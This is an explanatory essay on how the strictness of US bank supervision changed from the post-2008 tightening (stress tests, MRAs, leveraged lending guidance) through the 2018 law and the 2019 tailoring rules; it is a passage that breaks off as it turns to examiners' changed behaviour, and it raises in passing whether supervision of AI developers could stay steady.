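# How US bank supervision has tightened and loosened since 2008, and whether supervision of AI developers could stay steady

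## What do bank supervisors do?

Bank supervisors are government agencies that continually examine individual banks and press them to correct weaknesses. In the United States, most of this work happens in private, under broad statutes that leave much to the judgement of whoever runs the agencies. The agencies' strictness, meaning how readily they criticise, downgrade or penalise a bank in a given condition, has changed several times since the 2008 financial crisis, while the statutes have changed little. Anyone proposing similar supervision of AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) has to ask whether its strictness would change too.

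### Regulation and supervision

Regulation means the rules that banks must follow. For example, a minimum capital ratio requires the owners' stake in a bank to equal at least a set share of its assets, so that losses fall on the owners before they reach depositors. The rule is public and applies to every bank of a given type, and checking whether a bank meets it is mostly arithmetic.

Another bank might comfortably meet the ratio but assume, when it models how rising interest rates would affect its earnings, that depositors will leave their money where it is, whatever other banks pay. No rule forbids the assumption. An examiner supervises the bank by working through the model and, on finding the assumption implausible, telling the board of directors to fix it.

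Supervisors also check that banks obey the rules. But their work goes well beyond compliance, as Federal Reserve Bank of New York economists Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017) point out in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*. What examiners learn inside banks informs the writing of new rules.

*Why is bank enforcement declining?*, from the think tank Brookings, compares regulations to laws and supervisors to the police who enforce them. Bill Dudley, a former president of the New York Fed, prefers to compare supervisors to fire wardens. A fire warden may object to paint cans stacked beside a boiler before anything has burned, and much of supervision consists of such objections. The strictness of supervision can change independently of the rules. An agency may loosen its rules but enforce the remaining ones more strictly, or write demanding rules and let breaches pass.

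### Who supervises which bank

Three federal banking agencies supervise US banks, and a bank's main federal supervisor depends largely on its charter (its licence to operate). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, which hold federal charters. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, supervises state-chartered banks that have chosen to join the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises those that have not. State agencies also examine state-chartered banks.

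The FDIC supervises more institutions than the OCC and the Fed combined. *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention*, a 2026 joint rule of the OCC and FDIC, puts the number at 2,700 for the FDIC and 986 for the OCC. The Fed supervised about 700 state banks at the end of 2025, based on counts in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*. The FDIC also insures deposits across the whole system, whichever agency examines the bank. There were 4,238 insured banks and savings institutions in the second quarter of 2026 (FDIC 2026).

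A large banking group answers to several agencies because the Fed supervises every company that owns a bank, in addition to its own state banks. Suppose a holding company owns a national bank that issues credit cards. The Fed supervises the parent and the OCC supervises the bank. If the bank has more than $10 billion in assets, another agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, has the main responsibility for supervising how it treats cardholders. The eight largest US groups held $16.7 trillion in assets at the end of 2025, more than five times the assets of the 3,316 community banking organisations that the Fed also oversees, so these overlaps cover most of the system's assets.

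The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators* (2020) describes a weakness in this arrangement. Banks may seek out the agency they think is most lax, and agencies funded partly by bank fees may have a reason to accommodate them. In 1978 Congress set up a council of the agencies to promote uniform examination standards, but the agencies remained separate, and each still decides how strictly to supervise banks.

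### Why governments supervise banks at all

In most industries, federal examiners do not visit companies to check whether their profits are safe. They examine banks because banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at short notice and lend the money out for years. Even a healthy bank cannot repay everybody at once. If depositors suspect that others are about to withdraw, each has a reason to withdraw first, and the resulting run can destroy the bank by forcing it to sell assets at a loss.

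Governments respond with safety nets. The FDIC guarantees deposits up to a limit, and the Fed lends to banks that are short of cash. These measures calm depositors but also give them less reason to care how the bank uses their money. The bank's owners keep the gains from risky loans, while the insurance fund, and possibly the taxpayer in the end, covers the losses. The Congressional Research Service gives the standard argument that safety nets reduce failures but also encourage banks to take more risk, so governments regulate and supervise banks to limit that risk.

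A bank's failure can also harm people who have no dealings with it. If many banks fail, or one very large one does, credit can dry up and the economy can fall into recession. A bank's owners decide how much risk it takes, but they do not bear these wider losses. The case for supervising AI developers rests mainly on this kind of harm to outsiders, because the developers hold no insured deposits and have no depositors who could start a run.

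The usual argument for having supervisors as well as rules is that banks change faster than rules do. Some opponents of the OCC and FDIC's 2026 rule made this argument, citing 2008 as a case in which regulation failed to keep up with new products and practices. An examiner can object to a new product in the month it appears, but the objection rests on the examiner's opinion.

### From examination to enforcement

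The law generally requires a full on-site examination of every bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Between visits, supervisors read the detailed accounts that banks file each quarter and ask for more information if something looks wrong. They examine the largest banking groups several times a year, and some agency staff work permanently in those groups' offices.

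Examiners use their findings to give each bank a CAMELS rating, a confidential score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and overall. A poor rating can raise the bank's insurance premiums and lead to an earlier re-examination. The Fed rates holding companies on separate scales. As American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* explains, a large group that the Fed deems "well managed" is eligible to expand into activities that are closed to others, so its rating affects its business even though the rating is private.

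How examiners respond to the bank's doubtful interest-rate model depends on how serious they think the flaw is. If they think it minor, they make a supervisory observation, a suggestion the bank is free to ignore. If they think it could do serious financial harm, they issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), a confidential written finding to the managers and the board that describes what is wrong and what a repaired model would look like. The Fed has a more urgent version, the matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA). The OCC and FDIC give a similar example, writing that in 2022 a bank's vulnerability to a sharp rise in interest rates could have been grounds for an MRA. If the bank is slow to fix the problem, or the problem proves large, supervisors may lower its rating and press it into an informal agreement. The next step is formal enforcement action, which can mean an order to stop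 a practice, a fine or, at the extreme, the end of the bank's deposit insurance. For many of these actions the agency must show an "unsafe or unsound practice", a phrase that Congress never defined. Supervisors can skip steps, and a bank that disagrees with a finding can appeal.

The MRA, the main tool of supervision, developed more through practice than through any statute written for it. Instructions to national bank examiners from 1951 already treated "matters requiring attention" as one of the most important parts of an examination report, before the agencies had general enforcement powers. The OCC and FDIC derive the MRA from their broad authority to examine banks. They require banks to act on MRAs, but under their 2026 rule, failing to do so is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. Much of an MRA's force therefore comes from what the bank expects to happen if it does nothing.

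### Why so little of it is public

Ratings, MRAs and most correspondence are confidential between a bank and its agency. Banks give supervisors information in confidence, and news of a poor rating could set off a run, which supervision is meant to prevent. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, acknowledges that this confidentiality leaves outsiders with limited information about an important public function.

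According to published totals, the Fed had 1,007 MRAs and MRIs open at community banking organisations at the end of 2025, or about one for every three organisations, and 121 at the eight largest US groups, or about 15 each. These totals do not identify the banks, but formal enforcement actions do, so researchers often count those actions to measure strictness.

The number of public orders is a poor gauge of strictness on its own. Fewer orders could mean that banks are behaving better, that supervisors are more forgiving, or that supervisors are settling the same problems in private. Brookings concedes the last possibility but argues that a move from public orders to private warnings would itself be a form of laxity. That view is defensible, but an outsider cannot tell from the count which of these things has happened.

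### Where the discretion lies

Supervisors first choose what to look at. Until 2026 the Fed ran large annual reviews, asking the same questions of nearly all of the 33 big domestic and foreign banking groups that rank below the top eight. It now picks smaller sets of firms, varies the questions, and holds a review only when it judges that the benefits outweigh the costs. Examiners may take longer to notice a weakness in a firm left out of a review, but they gain time for riskier firms.

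Supervisors also decide what counts as a weakness. Banks asked the OCC and FDIC to publish a list of prudent practices and set a numerical threshold for "material" harm. The agencies refused both requests, saying that these were matters for examiner judgement, "based on objective facts and sound reasoning", and that a numerical test would give a false sense of precision. They are probably right about the precision, but relying on judgement means that two competent examiners, or two sets of agency leaders, can read the same file and disagree. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision (the governor who leads its oversight of banks), told Congress in June 2026 that many earlier MRAs had cited flaws of procedure or documentation. In *Supervision and regulation*, she presented this as misdirected effort. Some who objected to the OCC and FDIC rule see sloppy procedures as an early sign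 of financial trouble, but the two agencies say their experience does not support this.

Examiners also have discretion over timing. They have often kept an MRA open after the bank finished its repairs, to see whether the repairs would last. The OCC and FDIC now say that this practice inflates the number of open findings and distracts boards. Some of the delay has been due to slow record-keeping. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings* that an inspector general found Fed staff took "several months" to update their records after banks had resolved the issues. Delay can also help a bank, when examiners repeatedly give managers another quarter to deal with a problem.

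Finally, supervisors decide whether to escalate. The Fed says they "may" go further if deficiencies are "sufficiently significant", and both terms leave the choice to them.

### What can change without a new law

Because so much rests on judgement, the people who steer that judgement can alter supervision a good deal while the statutes stay as they are. They have at least these means:

- New leaders can bring different priorities, and the staff below them work to those priorities. At the Fed, the regional Reserve Banks carry out examinations under authority that the Board in Washington delegates to them.
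- Agencies can hire or shed examiners and rearrange those they have. They fund themselves, largely from fees and, in the Fed's case, from interest on its assets, so they need no annual vote of money from Congress. In October 2026 the Fed announced that it would regroup its bank supervision into five regions, according to Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*.
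- Manuals and internal instructions tell examiners where to spend their time. In October 2025 the Fed issued operating principles that directed them towards significant threats to a bank's safety and away from paperwork. It published the document the following month and revised it in May 2026, as the Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) recounts.
- Guidance, an agency's published statement of its expectations, lacks the force of law, but banks often treat it as a rule. In 2013 the agencies issued guidance on the risks of deposit advances, small loans that customers repaid from their next pay. Most of the banks that offered them stopped.
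- Thresholds settle how large a bank must be before tougher standards apply, and how serious a flaw must be before it earns an MRA. In February 2026 the Fed began to review every open safety-and-soundness finding against its new principles, and it closed some and reduced others to observations.

Ratings can also change because the definitions behind them change. The Federal Reserve's revised rating scale for large banking groups took effect on 16 January 2026, and a larger share of those groups counted as well managed at the end of that month than at the end of December. The Fed attributes the increase to the new definition of "well managed".

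## How did supervision tighten after the 2008 crisis?

Official investigators blamed supervisors more for failing to use their powers before 2008 than for lacking them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the causes of the crisis, concluded in 2011 that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it. The commission's four Republican appointees dissented from its report. Inspectors general who reviewed the failures of smaller banks often found that examiners had noticed a dangerous concentration of property loans but had not made the bank reduce it.

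### What the New York Fed found about itself

In 2009 Bill Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a business school professor and former investment banker, to help work out what the New York Fed should learn from the crisis. Beim spent the summer on the question with eight of its senior vice presidents. Their report was confidential and became public only because the commission subpoenaed it and posted it online.

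*Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014) summarised the findings for a Senate subcommittee. Officers deferred too much to their superiors, and the whole organisation deferred too much to the banks. Supervisors were therefore "less aggressive in finding issues or in following up on them". Staff were afraid to speak up, and colleagues seeking consensus vetted ideas "to death". An examiner who spotted a weakness might have to persuade several layers of colleagues before anyone raised it forcefully with the bank.

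Beim calls this the "weak form" of regulatory capture, in which an agency fails to strictly enforce rules that companies dislike. In the strong form, an agency gives companies something they want, such as protection from competitors. He found a great deal of the weak form, but no evidence that the New York Fed put banks' interests ahead of the public's.

Beim thinks this happens because many examiners hope for a better-paid job at a bank, and all of them need banks to explain what the banks are doing. In 1979, when he ran investment banking at Bankers Trust, he began to sell swaps, then a new kind of derivative. About a year later the New York Fed sent a team to learn about them, and after several hours of explanation the team still had only an elementary understanding. Examiners who depend on this help have a reason to stay on good terms with the bankers who give it.

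### Stress tests and the power to object

The agencies ran their first big stress test in early 2009, during the crisis. They estimated how much the 19 largest bank holding companies would lose if the recession proved deeper than expected. Supervisors normally kept such judgements private, but in May they published each company's results. Ten of the companies had to add a total of about $75 billion in capital. More than a year later, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main banking law to follow the crisis, made regular stress tests compulsory.

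From 2011 the Fed ran a yearly successor, the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR), which also covered each company's planned payments to shareholders. As a simplified example, suppose a bank has $100 billion of capital against $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 10%. In the Fed's imagined recession it loses $45 billion, cutting the ratio to 5.5%. If the minimum is 5%, the bank passes. But if it also plans to pay out $10 billion in dividends and share purchases over the same period, the ratio drops to 4.5%. The Fed can then object to the plan, which blocks the higher payments.

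The Fed could also object on qualitative grounds. A bank with plenty of capital by the Fed's numbers could still fail the review if the Fed did not trust the bank's own models, data or internal checks. In March 2014, the Fed objected to Citigroup's plan even though the bank's capital stayed above the minimum, because it found that Citigroup could not reliably project revenue and losses in parts of its global business. Supervisors had raised some of these problems before, and Citigroup had not fixed them well enough. The Fed announced the objection publicly, and Citigroup had to shelve a planned dividend increase.

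The qualitative objection made private criticism much harder to ignore. A bank that was slow to respond to an MRA about its capital models could now expect a public failure and angry shareholders, whereas before it had to guess at the consequences. But no formula determined how good the models had to be, so the result depended heavily on the Fed's judgement.

### A central committee and shared expectations

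Beim's report dealt with one regional Reserve Bank, but the Fed changed how it supervised large firms nationwide. According to the Federal Reserve (2018), it created the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee (LISCC) in 2010 to oversee supervision of the largest firms, whose failure would do the most damage. The committee brings together staff with different specialties, who also compare the firms with each other. People outside an examination team now have a chance to notice if the team has grown too close to its bank.

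Beim thought the Fed was wrong to move authority to Washington. He wanted junior officers to have more responsibility and more encouragement to disagree. A central committee has the power to overrule bold teams as well as timid ones.

Comparing firms became a distinct method of supervision. In a horizontal review, examiners look at the same practice in several firms at once, such as capital planning or how bonuses are set. If most of the firms assume that some depositors will flee in a crisis and one assumes that none will, examiners can easily spot the difference. The risk is that examiners start holding every firm to the best firm's practice. Aiken and Williams (2025), in *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told Fed staff to judge firms against supervisory expectations, not the best practice in the group.

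The Fed set out those expectations in December 2012 in letter SR 12-17, *Consolidated Supervision Framework for Large Financial Institutions*. The letter applied to the LISCC firms and to other banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. The Fed wanted to make a large firm less likely to fail and to limit the damage to everyone else if it did.

For the first aim, the Fed wanted firms to hold more capital and liquidity than the rules required, enough to keep lending through a crisis. It expected boards to decide how much risk the firm would take and to make sure that pay did not reward people for exceeding it. It also expected firms to write recovery plans with triggers for early action. For the second aim, it wanted firms to plan how to keep critical operations running and how to go through bankruptcy without government support. Dodd-Frank required the bankruptcy plans, but much of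 the rest was the Fed's own view of good management.

The Federal Reserve (2012) described its letter as a summary of changes it had made in recent years, so examiners had begun to work in the new way before the Fed published a full account of it.

The OCC also began to press the largest national banks to meet "heightened expectations" after the crisis, and in 2014 it turned these into formal guidelines, generally for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Under these heightened standards, a bank needs a written framework for governing risk and three separate groups of staff to carry it out. The people who make loans or trade are responsible for the risks they take, an independent risk team checks them, and internal auditors check both. If a bank falls short, the OCC can demand a plan to fix the problem and issue an order if the bank does not follow through. The OCC took public comment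 before adopting the guidelines, which the Fed did not need to do for a supervisory letter.

### The end of observations

The Federal Reserve's *Standard Terminology for Communication of Examination/Inspection Findings* (2008) let examiners issue a Matter Requiring Immediate Attention (MRIA), a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA) or a non-binding observation. In June 2013 its *Supervisory Considerations for the Communication of Supervisory Findings* (SR 13-13) replaced those instructions, abolished observations as a separate category and made MRAs firmer.

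| | 2008 instructions | 2013 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A suggestion, with no deadline, reply or follow-up | No longer a separate category |
| Typical wording of an MRA | The bank "should" or "is expected to" act | The bank "is required to" act |
| Reply to an MRA | The board or senior managers should reply in writing | The board must reply in writing |

The Fed's stated reason was to focus directors' attention on real deficiencies. Examiners could still include advice in the text of a report, but if they expected the bank to act on a point, they had to make it an MRA or an MRIA.

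Suppose an examiner finds that a bank's model works well but its documentation is out of date. Before 2013, she could record an observation, and the managers could decide whether to act on it. After 2013, she could either mention the problem in passing, which the bank could ignore, or issue an MRA. An MRA required the bank to set a timetable, the directors to reply, and someone at the Reserve Bank to check the fix. Examiners could also no longer downgrade an MRA to an observation when circumstances changed. The 2008 instructions had allowed this, for instance when a bank dropped expansion plans that had required a new computer system.

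In its 2013 guidance, the Federal Reserve also told examiners to consider the number of MRAs and MRIAs when they rated a bank, and said that a large number might justify enforcement action. Several minor findings could therefore count against a bank together, even if none was serious.

Examiners had an incentive to turn their old observations into MRAs, especially those whom investigators had just criticised for not following up. The Fed did not instruct them to do this, and a careful examiner could have avoided it. Banking Exchange's *Reconsidering regulatory warnings* reported that a large bank could have 100 or more MRAs open at once, and that its board had to sign off on each. By 2017 the Fed conceded that this was "almost surely distracting" directors from other work. In 2025 it decided to bring observations back.

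### The leveraged lending guidance

Leveraged loans are large loans to companies that have, or will soon have, a lot of debt. Private equity firms often use them to buy companies. A bank usually arranges the loan and sells most of it to investors. The OCC recalled that when investors lost interest, banks were left holding large amounts of risky loans they had promised to make, and that many of the contracts gave lenders little protection.

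In March 2013 the three agencies replaced their 2001 guidance on these loans with a stricter version. It included two numerical benchmarks:

- Debt of more than six times a company's yearly earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) "raises concerns" in most industries.
- A borrower should generally be able to repay at least half of its total debt within five to seven years.

For example, a company that earns $100 million a year and borrows $700 million has debt of seven times earnings, which is over the first benchmark. To meet the second, it would have to repay $350 million within seven years, or $50 million a year on average.

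Because the guidance was not a regulation, a bank did not break the law merely by lending at seven times earnings. But Mondaq's *US regulators issue final guidance on leveraged lending*, a law firm's summary, warned that banks departing from the guidance could expect at least supervisory criticism.

Banks were slow to respond to the guidance on leveraged loans. *Wall Street faces toughest regulatory challenge yet on new loan review* (Adler and Haunss, 2015) reported that the average debt on large buyouts rose from 6.11 times earnings when the guidance took effect to 6.96 times in the third quarter of 2014. Supervisors sent MRAs (matters requiring attention) in the third quarter of 2013. *Fed warns of more action on leveraged loans* (Buyouts, 2014) reported that a Fed official publicly threatened "stronger supervisory action" in May 2014. It also reported that sources thought the OCC was pursuing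 the guidance more zealously than the Fed, so agencies could evidently apply the same text with different strictness at the same time.

In the summer or early autumn of 2014, the Fed sent Credit Suisse a confidential letter citing its leveraged lending as a "matter requiring immediate attention". The news leaked, and bankers told Buyouts that other banks were also holding back from highly indebted deals. "Banks will not go up against the regulators," one said. The letter seems to have had more effect than the published guidance had in a year.

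In November the agencies published the results of their yearly review of large shared loans, with a special report on leveraged lending. Examiners had looked at 782 leveraged borrowers with $623 billion in loans and commitments. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Shared National Credits Program 2014 Leveraged Loan Supplement* (2014) gives these findings:

- Examiners criticised 33.2% of leveraged loans by value, against 3.3% of other large shared loans. To criticise a loan here means to rate it below a pass.
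- They found weak structures in 31% of the leveraged deals from the past year, mostly because high debt came with few protections for the lender.
- They found departures from the guidance at every large bank that arranged such loans.

Leveraged loans are risky by nature, so the first figure does not prove that banks had become careless. It is more telling that 77% of borrowers in deals made after 1 June 2013 expected to be able to repay half their debt within seven years, down from 83% in earlier deals. By this measure, lending had got worse since the guidance came out, even though the figures rely on borrowers' own forecasts.

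The agencies said they would review the business more often, and that banks unwilling or unable to manage the risks should stop making such loans until they improved. They also published answers to frequently asked questions because bankers had complained that the guidance was unclear. Bankers and lawyers told Adler and Haunss in 2015 that the guidance still left some lending practices unclear. One lawyer complained that regulators had first presented six times earnings as very bad, and then as not quite a firm limit but still bad.

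By June 2015, average debt on large buyouts had fallen to 5.98 times earnings, just under the benchmark. The share of large buyouts with debt above seven times earnings fell from 42% in the second quarter of 2014 to 6.7% a year later. Lenders that the agencies did not supervise took over some of the business.

### What the GAO decided

In 2017 Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the leveraged lending guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and lets Congress overturn it through a fast procedure. The banking agencies had not sent the guidance to Congress. They argued that it was not binding and only explained how they would use their discretion.

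GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017) agreed that the guidance was a general statement of policy, set no "binding norm" and did not decide the outcome of any examination. But it concluded that the guidance was still a rule under the Act, so the agencies should have sent it to Congress. The Act's definition of a rule covers most agency statements that apply to the future and are meant to implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy, whether or not they are binding.

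Critics of supervision welcomed the decision, but it did not establish that the agencies had made binding law in secret. The 2014 review gives the agencies some support. Examiners criticised 54% of the new loans to borrowers with debt above six times earnings and let the other 46% pass, so they gave the benchmark a lot of weight but did not treat it as an absolute limit.

Cleary Gottlieb's *GAO determines interagency leveraged lending guidance is a rule* (2017) pointed out that the decision still left much supervisory guidance potentially open to challenge, because agencies had rarely sent it to Congress. The leveraged lending guidance itself stayed in place for another eight years, until the OCC and FDIC withdrew from it in December 2025 (OCC, *Leveraged Lending*, 2025).

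### The banks' complaint and the supervisors' reply

Banks had two main objections to the new approach. They said examiners spent too much time on procedures and paperwork and too little on the risks that could cause a bank to fail. They also said agencies were making rules in secret, through letters and confidential findings, without the public comment that a regulation requires. Critics made a similar charge about Operation Choke Point, a Justice Department campaign that began in 2013 and pressured banks serving payday lenders and some other businesses.

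Supervisors argued that weak controls had come before the losses. In SR 12-17, the Federal Reserve wrote that significant weaknesses in firms' capital, liquidity and risk management had "contributed to the failure or near failure of many financial firms" during the crisis. If examiners wait until a problem shows up in a bank's accounts, it may be too late to fix.

The leveraged lending reviews show how hard it can be to separate process from risk. Examiners criticised banks for using out-of-date valuations and for relying on the forecasts of the private equity firms behind the deals. These are procedural faults, but a bank with a poor valuation does not know how much it could recover if the borrower defaults. Out-of-date documentation for a model that works is much less clearly a risk. The Fed's account also does not show how many banks had equally poor controls and came through the crisis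 unharmed, so it is not enough to establish how much any particular flaw matters.

Supervisors did not become strict about everything, however. In November 2014, the same month the agencies promised more reviews of leveraged lending, a U.S. Senate subcommittee held a hearing on reports that the New York Fed had gone back to "business as usual". Carmen Segarra, an outspoken examiner the New York Fed had dismissed, had secretly recorded colleagues discussing Goldman Sachs. Beim told the senators that in the recordings the lead supervisor promised to press the bank hard but was timid when it was time to do so. Beim had also studied the New York Fed's examinations in 1997 and given advice close to what banks would later ask for. He thought examiners got lost in low-level detail and recommended that they start with how a bank planned to make money and what risks that involved.

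## What did the 2018 law and its aftermath loosen?

Between 2018 and 2021, the rules for large banks became looser, and the Fed's examiners became slower to criticise banks and to escalate. These two changes resulted from different decisions. Congress required some of the rule changes and the agencies chose the rest, while the change in examiners' behaviour came from the agencies themselves.

### What Congress changed

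The Dodd-Frank Act had told the Fed to apply extra requirements, called enhanced prudential standards, to banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. These covered capital, liquidity, stress tests and bankruptcy plans. The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which President Donald Trump signed in May 2018, raised the threshold at which they apply automatically to $250 billion. As the law firm Chapman (2018) explained, it treated smaller groups in two ways:

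- For groups with less than $100 billion in assets, the enhanced standards had to end.
- For groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion, most of the standards would lapse after 18 months, unless the agencies decided that keeping them was appropriate to protect financial stability.

The groups whose failure could threaten the global financial system stayed under the enhanced standards whatever their size.

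The law had support in both parties, but much more among Republicans. ProPublica's *S.2155* lists 13 Republicans, 12 Democrats and an independent who sat with the Democrats as cosponsors. The Senate passed the bill by 67 votes to 31, with 50 Republicans, 16 Democrats and one independent in favour, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 54*. The House passed it by 258 to 159, and ProPublica's *House Vote 216* shows 225 Republicans and 33 Democrats in favour. Across both chambers, only one Republican voted against the bill, while most Democrats in each chamber opposed it.

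The 2018 law was a compromise. In June 2017 the House had passed the Financial CHOICE Act, a much broader rewrite of Dodd-Frank. According to *Half a Loaf* (2018), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, it never had much chance in the Senate because many of its provisions could not attract Democrats.

Supporters talked mostly about small lenders. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said in a statement carried by the Augusta Free Press that the bill would relieve credit unions and community banks while keeping larger banks under the rules he had helped write after the crisis. The White House also promised relief for "thousands of community banks and credit unions". The Act did help small lenders in other ways, but raising the $50 billion threshold helped far bigger banks, since no community bank had been anywhere near it. Christopher Peterson of the Consumer Federation of America objected in *Congress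 Votes to Increase the Risk of Bank Bailouts* (2018) that the bill "makes a future banking crisis more likely".

### The four categories

In October 2019 the agencies decided which requirements would apply to each banking group with at least $100 billion in assets. The Fed issued a rule on the enhanced standards, and all three agencies issued a companion rule on capital and liquidity, *Changes to Applicability Thresholds for Regulatory Capital and Liquidity Requirements* (2019). Both rules sort these groups into four categories.

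Size matters most, but a smaller group can move up a category if it does a lot of business across borders or relies heavily on short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed briefly from sources such as other financial firms. These lenders can refuse to renew the loans if they get nervous. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2019) describes the categories for US groups as follows.

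| Category | Which groups | Change in requirements |
|---|---|---|
| I | The US groups that matter most to the global system | Little or none |
| II | At least $700 billion in assets, or $75 billion in cross-border activity | Little or none |
| III | At least $250 billion in assets, or $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure | Modest reduction |
| IV | Other groups with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets | Large reduction |

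The Federal Reserve (2019) estimated that the changes would cut required capital by 0.6% and required liquid assets by 2% across all banks with at least $100 billion in assets. These averages include the largest banks, whose requirements hardly changed, so they understate the effect on banks in the bottom category.

### A $150 billion bank before and after

Suppose a US bank has $150 billion in assets, takes mostly ordinary deposits and does little business abroad. It falls into Category IV.

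| | Before | After the 2019 rules |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own stress tests | Twice a year | Not required |
| The Fed's stress test | Every year | Every two years |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | 70% of the full requirement | Not required |
| The bank's own liquidity stress test | Every month | Every quarter |
| Bankruptcy plan for the holding company | Every year on paper, less often in practice | Not required |
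| Capital plan | Every year | Every year |
| Ordinary capital ratios | Apply | Apply |

The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, as estimated by a standard formula. If the formula gives $20 billion of net withdrawals for this bank, the old rule required it to hold 70% of that, or $14 billion, and the new rule required it to hold nothing.

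The bank still had to run its own liquidity stress tests and hold a buffer large enough to cover the projected outflow. Fed staff thought this was sufficient for banks that relied on stable deposits. But the size of the buffer now depended on the bank's own model, and on whether examiners noticed overly optimistic assumptions in it. Removing the standard ratio therefore made the agencies more reliant on supervision.

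At the October 2019 meeting, Fed Chair Jerome Powell asked how supervisors would keep track of risks at banks that the Fed now stress-tested only every other year. Staff replied that examiners would still review each bank's capital planning every year.

The rules loosened more for a bank of the same size with at least $10 billion in foreign exposure. The old rules had grouped it with banks above $250 billion, so it faced the full liquidity ratio and had to count unrealised losses on some of its bonds against its capital. The Federal Reserve later showed that Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, would have faced both requirements under the old rules.

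### What Congress required and what the agencies chose

At the same meeting Richard Clarida, the Fed's Vice Chair, asked staff which parts of the rules the new law required. They answered that the law had raised the minimum threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion and had given the Board discretion over banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Governor Lael Brainard pointed out that the rules also relaxed requirements for banks above $250 billion. Staff said this change, which the law had not required, was consistent with the law and came from earlier work on tailoring (fitting requirements to a bank's size and risk).

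| Change | Who decided |
|---|---|
| End of enhanced standards between $50 billion and $100 billion | Congress |
| End of holding-company bankruptcy plans between $100 billion and $250 billion | Congress made this the default, and the agencies chose not to keep the plans |
| No liquidity coverage ratio for most groups between $100 billion and $250 billion | The agencies |
| Liquidity coverage ratio cut by 15% for groups between $250 billion and $700 billion that use less short-term funding | The agencies |
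| Option for groups between $250 billion and $700 billion to leave unrealised gains and losses out of their capital | The agencies |

The agencies could have loosened the rules further. Republicans in both chambers of Congress had written to the Fed urging it to drop every enhanced standard for banks under $250 billion, according to *A Measure of Regulatory Relief for Mid-Size Banks*, from the think tank American Action Forum. The Fed kept some of them. For Category III banks with less short-term funding, the agencies had proposed setting the liquidity ratio at 70% to 85% of the full requirement, and they chose 85%.

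### The argument over the 2019 rules

Powell said the toughest requirements would stay on the largest and most complex banks, and that the Fed should impose no more burden than it needed to. Staff added that large banks had more than doubled their capital and liquidity since the crisis. The agencies had found no faults that needed fixing in earlier bankruptcy plans from the smaller and simpler groups. Randal Quarles, the Vice Chair for Supervision, described the overall effect on capital and liquidity as minimal.

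The Fed's Board approved the rules four to one, with Brainard dissenting. The FDIC approved the joint rule three to one, with Director Martin Gruenberg dissenting, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2019).

Brainard had voted for the changes the law required but objected to the rest, both when the Fed proposed them in 2018 and when it adopted them. Her main concern was liquidity. Brainard (2019), in *Statement by Governor Lael Brainard*, calculated that the liquid assets required under the liquidity coverage ratio would fall by $167 billion for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion, nearly 9% of their total assets, and by $34 billion for banks between $250 billion and $700 billion. These reductions look large beside the Fed's estimate of 2%. Brainard counted only that ratio, and the banks still had to hold buffers under their own stress tests, which may explain some of the gap.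 She argued that such buffers are harder for outsiders to verify than a standard public ratio.

She also doubted that a bank had to be very large or complex to cause serious trouble. In the 2008 crisis, two banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets ran so short of cash that other banks had to take them over, and a third, with about $300 billion, failed. She argued that by 2019 the largest banks were less likely to be available to rescue a bank of this size, so the deposit insurance fund could face heavy losses. These cases show that such banks can do wider damage, but not how much the liquidity ratio, which did not exist in 2008, would have helped.

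Brainard's other main objection was to the option to ignore unrealised losses. Suppose a bank pays $10 billion for bonds that fall to $9 billion when interest rates rise. If it must count the loss, its capital drops by $1 billion, ignoring tax. If it opts out, its reported capital stays the same until it sells. In her *Statement on Proposals to Modify Enhanced Prudential Standards for Large Banking Organizations* (2018), she cited a staff estimate that the option would raise the affected banks' reported capital ratios by about half a percentage point without changing their ability to absorb losses. Investors had stopped trusting reported capital during the crisis for this reason.

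Brainard saw little to gain from loosening the rules. Banks were making good profits and lending freely, and she thought they should keep their buffers until a full economic cycle had tested them. She also disputed that the liquidity ratio was a heavy burden, since it already varied with how each bank funded itself. The case for loosening was stronger for paperwork, such as bankruptcy plans from simple banks, than for liquid assets and capital, which protect a bank directly.

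Brainard also dissented on related changes. In *Statement on Proposals to Modify Enhanced Prudential Standards for Foreign Banks* (2019), she objected to looser requirements for foreign banks with large US operations. Two days before the October vote, she opposed changes to the Volcker rule, which bars banks from speculative trading on their own account. She warned in *Statement on Final Rule to Modify the Volcker Rule* (2019) that the new version relied too heavily on banks policing themselves.

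### How supervisors' behaviour changed

Cleary Gottlieb's *Agencies Adopt Final Rules Tailoring Enhanced Prudential Standards* warned clients that the relief from the looser rules would depend largely on whether examiners stopped expecting banks to meet the old ones.

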